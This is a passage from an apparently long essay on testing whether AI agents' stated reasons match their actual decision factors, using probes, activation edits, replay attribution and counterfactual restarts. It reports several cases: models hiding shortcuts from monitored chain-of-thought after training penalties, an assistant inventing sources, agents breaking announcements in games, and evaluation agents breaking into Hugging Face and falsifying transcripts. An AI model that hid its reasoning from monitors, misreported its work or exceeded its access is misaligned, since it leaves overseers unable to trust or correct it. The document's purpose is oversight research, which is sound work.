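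Okcu and colleagues, with good reason, don't conclude that the model ignores the information at that point. From that point, they could read how firmly the model preferred its move, but their edits tried to change which move it preferred. The edits also left the rest of the written reasoning in place, so the model could still use it.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had more success with editing activations in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model acting as a web agent, a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it tried an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. A probe could partly predict this before the model wrote anything. Given one step with an invented action and one with a valid action, it would pick out the invented one about 80% of the time.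 Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

But much of the edit's effect disappeared after a small change to how the prompt listed the actions. A tester who builds such an edit for the delivery agent would have to check it again whenever the operator changes the layout of the route list. Second copies were also a problem with the web agent. Scrambling the model's activations for the action list changed its choice only if the list was the sole source of the value it needed. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its history.

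### Hiring decisions with an unmentioned cause

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) combines a counterfactual test, a search of the written reasoning and an activation edit in its hiring experiments. Language models decided which applicants to interview from real résumés, with names changed to signal race and gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, and this worked when the prompts were simple. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

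Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and GPT-4o to check the reasoning of several commercial models in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased. They found no mention of race or gender as a reason for any decision. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, which selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision, and the model never acknowledged that signal in its reasoning. Some of these reversals could be due to chance if the model's answers vary between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap.

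Up to this point, the evidence is behavioural. The edit adds evidence about what inside a model carries the bias. Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of artificial examples and compared a model's average activations for Black and White people, and for men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction, *u*, scaled to length 1. For any activation *v*, the edit is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

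where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every applicant has the same value, *b*, along that direction, while the rest of the activation is unchanged. The researchers applied this at every layer and every token, for race and gender together.

Editing four open models reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B had a racial gap of 11 points with a realistic prompt. The edits did little other damage, lowering MMLU scores by between 0.1 and 3.7 points and changing average interview rates in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points. This matters because a smaller gap in a badly damaged model would be weak evidence about what caused the gap.

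The edit also worked when the résumé only hinted at race. With names removed, models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over applicants with ties to Georgetown or Emory. Removing the directions, which came from unrelated examples about race and gender, greatly reduced this gap too. This suggests the models were probably using an inference about race, although a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

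Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of one set of models and edited a different set, because editing requires access to a model's internals. Their study therefore doesn't show, for any single model, both that the reasoning omitted race and that an internal representation of race caused the decision. Repeating the search on the open models they edited would test both claims on the same models.

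To test whether listing order affects the delivery agent's choice, swapping the two routes in the prompt is simpler than editing activations. Edits are more useful for testing the effect of something the agent infers, such as when the wording of a customer's message leads it to infer that the customer is in a hurry. A tester could neutralise that inference and refit the choice model. If the estimated exchange rate rose from 5 to 8 minutes per point, the inference had been lowering the weight on risk relative to time. None of the studies in this section measured an exchange rate this way.

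### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its builder trained it to detect. Newer tools produce sentences, so they can reveal influences nobody had thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

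The team used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In the descriptions, they found cases where the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it in writing, and they supported these findings with other methods.

A description might contain enough correct detail to reconstruct most of an activation and still include a false sentence. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that false claims do occur and that the text depends on which layer the tool reads. It recommends confirming even repeated themes independently.

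Explanations of trade-offs may be especially prone to this problem. The translator is itself a language model, so if it can tell from the activation that the agent is choosing a slower, safer route, it could fill in "accepting a delay to cut the risk" by guessing, just as the stranger in the first section would. *LatentQA* describes a related decoder that answers open-ended questions about activations. A tester could ask it which route the agent prefers and why, but its answer to "why" could also be a guess.

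Another tool, the J++ lens, identifies concepts at a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it finds intermediate results in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they describe the work as preliminary. If the delivery agent worked out a total of 54 for B without writing it down, such a tool might find that number. This would be better evidence of a calculation than a fluent sentence about risk.

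*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. If more of a model's reasoning goes unwritten, people who read only its text will catch fewer problems, so Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. If a decoded description of the delivery agent's activations mentions that A came first in the list, the tester should swap the order of the routes and run the agent again.

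## What has been observed in agents doing longer tasks

Rerunning the agent is simple when all its information is in one route list. On a longer job, a delivery agent may read a dispatcher's note, look up the customer in its memory, call a traffic service and write notes to itself before it picks a route. Any of these can determine the choice, and the deciding fact may have appeared twenty steps earlier, where a tester wouldn't think to look. Situations also rarely repeat, so a tester can't collect hundreds of comparable choices and use them to estimate how much weight the agent gives each factor.

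The agent may also write its report only at the end of the job, summarizing everything it did. If the software has shortened its record of the early steps by then to save space, the agent may have to explain a choice whose reasons it can no longer read.

### Finding the step that led to an action

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, start from a finished record and look for the step, and then the sentence, that did most to produce an action. They show the record to the model again, one piece at a time:

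1. Split the record into components C₁, C₂ and so on. Each is one message, tool result, memory or thought.
2. Show the model the components up to C_i and calculate the log-probability of the action *a* that it eventually took: ψ_i = log p(a | C₁, …, C_i).
3. Calculate each component's gain, g_i = ψ_i − ψ_(i−1). Large gains mark the steps that made the action much more likely.
4. Within those steps, score each sentence *s* by adding two numbers, where H is everything up to and including that step:

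Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | H)

Drop is high if the action becomes unlikely without the sentence. Hold is high if the sentence is nearly enough by itself.

For the delivery agent, the gains might look like this:

| What the agent has read so far | Chance that it takes A | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | 20% | |
| Plus the route list, with both times and risks | 25% | 0.22 |
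| Plus a memory of a complaint about a lost parcel | 75% | 1.10 |
| Plus a traffic report | 80% | 0.06 |

A tester can check the report "I accepted a delay to cut the risk" by comparing the steps it cites with the steps that have the largest gains. This report cites the risk, which hardly affected the choice until the agent read about the complaint. The report could still be true, because the complaint may have raised the delay the agent would accept from 4 minutes per point of risk to 8. In that case, the agent did choose A because of the risk, but only after the memory of the complaint had made risk count for more. A customer who took the report as a description of the agent's usual priorities would be wrong about the next delivery.

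Gains also depend on the order of the steps. If the agent had read the complaint first, the route list would probably have had the largest gain, because the two facts matter mainly together.

One of the eight cases in the study looks like a shift of this kind. A financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal. The user told it that an expensive laptop, bought against its advice, had helped them earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommended buying it. The message about the laptop had the largest gain. In another case, a delivery agent moved a drop-off from the front door to the garage after the user reported a rainstorm. The highest-scoring sentences were the memory entries for heavy rain and high risk, so a report that gave the storm as the reason would have matched the scores.

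In a third case, the gains contradicted the agent's own account. An AI research assistant searched for a report, didn't find it, claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual supposedly based on them. The user's request, which already described the report's main findings, had the largest gain. The assistant had apparently based the manual on the request and invented the sources.

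Qian and colleagues tested the sentence scores against human judgement. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The top-scoring sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for a simpler method that only removes sentences. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. Qian and colleagues did not test the ranking of steps this way.

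Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept human agreement as a measure of faithfulness, so this test supports only the claim that the method finds plausible causes in these records, which the researchers had mostly designed themselves.

A step can also have a large gain when it only passes along an earlier cause. In one fitness-advice case, the user mentioned a knee injury, the agent replied with a gentler plan, and later advice followed that plan. The agent's reply had the largest gain, though the injury was the reason for the gentler plan. A large gain is best treated as a suggestion about which fact to change in a new run.

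### A planned misstatement or a change of mind

Suppose the delivery agent tells a customer that the parcel will go by route A, and then sends it by B. It may have meant to mislead the customer, or it may have read a new traffic report. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separate these cases by recording a private plan, a public announcement and a final action, in that order. Applied to the delivery agent, their categories are:

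| | Private plan | Message to the customer | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | A | A | A |
| Planned misstatement | B | A | B |
| Change of mind | A | A | B |
| Planned misstatement, then abandoned | B | A | A |

The customer sees the same thing in both middle rows.

In the experiment, groups of five agents played six games from economics for ten rounds. One was the Diner's Dilemma, in which the five split a restaurant bill equally. Each agent earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive meal, that agent earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each, so an agent can gain by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one.

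Agents broke their announcements much more often in some games than in others. For each model, the table shows a low and a high rate when all five agents ran on that model.

| Model | A game with a low rate | A game with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (reward depends on the lowest effort in the group) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (reward depends on the lowest effort in the group) | 61.9% (one agent must pay a cost or all lose) |
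| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (overfishing destroys a shared lake) | 98.6% (a bar is fun only if under half attend) |

In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken announcements were planned: the agent's private plan already differed from what it announced. But in the game where one agent must take a loss for the group, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned. A change of mind makes sense there, because agents heard all the announcements before acting, and an agent that hears someone else volunteer no longer needs to.

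An agent can act against what it announced without harming anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, but they did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and they earned almost the maximum for the group.

Some models also became more honest without changing what they did. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, all five ordered the expensive meal in every round. About 90% of them announced the cheap meal in the first round, but by the fourth they all announced their orders truthfully. A tester who checked only the first round would have reached the opposite conclusion about the agents' honesty from one who checked only the fourth.

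The prompts probably raised the share of planned misstatements. They told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which suggests the two could differ. Before the final choice, the prompt also reminded each agent of its private plan. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is a self-report, so it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

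The measure compares an agent's actions but not its reasons. An agent would count as honest if it privately planned to take route A for a bonus, announced that it would take A "for safety", and then took A. Recording the agent's private reason as well would extend the design to cover stated trade-offs, though a model that misstates its reasons to customers might also misstate them in its plan.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

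Private plans and chains of thought are useful records only while a model has no incentive to keep things out of them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that training at Google accidentally created such an incentive. The company penalized shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. In one training run, the penalty also fell on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

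According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts themselves increased by that much, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 unmentioned), there were 126 at the end (46 unmentioned). Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

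In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, rather than something else, such as the model learning to write more briefly. However, the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes mistakes at Anthropic similar to Google's ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). It warns that observers may see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it didn't mean to. Later models could also inherit the problem if developers train them on the affected reasoning.

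Training may lead a model to leave things out of its reasoning even when penalties apply only to its final output. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports this in simple artificial tasks, where models that lost reward for admitting a certain kind of cheating in their output also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. An operator who penalizes the delivery agent for telling customers "I chose the cheaper route" could therefore end up with an agent that still chooses the cheaper route but writes only about risk, in both its messages and its logs.

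### Inferring a motive from logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's early account, relayed by The Decoder, the agents did this to steal solutions to the evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked.

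The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. The agents' circumstances also support the investigators' conclusion. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, so stolen answers would have added little. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check. Anyone who assumed the agents understood the scoring correctly would have struggled to explain why they cared so much about the check. The medical studies had the same identification problem, and here the agents' written reasoning helped to solve it by revealing a false belief.

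The records have serious gaps. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale, and some messages were missing. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. These agents may have made up sensible motives for the behavior they read about, a risk also present in the electricity-grid audit. About 700 agents took part, so some may not have shared the group's main motive.

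Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gain information that would help the other agents. The logs show that they accepted this trade-off, but not how much information an agent would have needed to accept a given risk of failure.

Changing a model's beliefs is a more direct test of a motive than reading its logs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes one such test, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI. Researchers use invented documents to teach a model what its grader and some other authority, such as its users, each like. They repeat this with versions of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning, and track which of the two the model tries to please. A growing preference for the grader suggests that training has made the model care about its score for its own sake. When vigji repeated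 the test on Olmo 3, an open model, no such growth appeared.

### Restarting a task with one fact changed

These records leave little doubt that agents sometimes misreport what they do, and they help identify the pressures involved. The games rewarded misleading announcements, Google's run penalized candid reasoning, and many of the OpenAI agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The records don't establish how often agents misreport in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues warn against applying their rates to deployed systems, and Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had joined a shared message board, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands.

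Nor can a log reveal which weight was decisive, since it usually contains one choice at one setting. A tester can get further by restarting the job from a saved point, which applies the single-decision counterfactual test to a long task. For the delivery agent, it could work like this:

1. Save everything the agent has just before it reads the route list, including its memory, files, settings and model version. Record the answers of every tool, so that later runs can reuse them.
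2. When the job is over, ask the agent for its reason and its exchange rate. Write down what the answer implies for each planned change before making any of them.
3. Restart from the saved point 50 times with nothing changed, to see how often the agent takes A.
4. Restart another 50 times with B's risk at 2% instead of 3%.
5. Do the same for facts that the report leaves out, starting with those that had the largest gains, and for one that shouldn't matter, such as the tracking number.

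Suppose the record also contains the complaint about a lost parcel and a dispatcher's note advising against route B. Three agents could all take A and report that they accepted a delay to cut the risk:

| Change | Rate of 8, ignores the complaint and the note | Rate of 4, raised to 8 by the complaint | Obeys the note, otherwise takes the faster route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| B's risk is 2% | B | B | A |
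| No complaint in memory | A | B | A |
| No dispatcher's note | A | A | B |

The report is false for the agent that obeys the note. It is true for the other two, but only the agent in the first column would make the same choice for a customer who had never complained.

If the share of runs that end in route A falls from 90% to 60%, the margin of error on that difference is about 16 percentage points with 50 restarts of each version. Fifty restarts are therefore enough to show that there is an effect, but not to measure its size precisely. To estimate the exchange rate, the tester can set B's risk to several values between 1% and 3% and find where the agent switches routes. A switch near 2.25% fits a rate of 8, and one near 2.67% fits a rate of 6.

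The hardest decision is where to restart. If the tester restarts just before the final choice, the agent's notes may still contain the old 3% figure, and the agent will read two different risks for the same route. Restarting before the agent first reads the figure avoids this, but the agent may then do something else, such as ask for a third route, and never face the original choice. The tester should count such runs as a separate outcome, because dropping them could hide an effect of the change. The agent may also ask its tools new questions, which have no recorded answers. A simulated tool can answer them, but an agent that recognises the simulation may behave as it does in an announced test.

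Qian and colleagues' replay is a starting point for this design. But they calculate how likely the original action was instead of letting the agent act again, and they remove sentences instead of changing the facts in them.

A tester can also use saved points to test the final summary separately from the decision. The tester keeps the route fixed and asks the agent for its reason twice, once with the full record and once with only the shortened history it would normally have. If the agent mentions the complaint only when it has the full record, the shortened history caused the omission, and the operator can fix that by keeping the relevant steps in that history.
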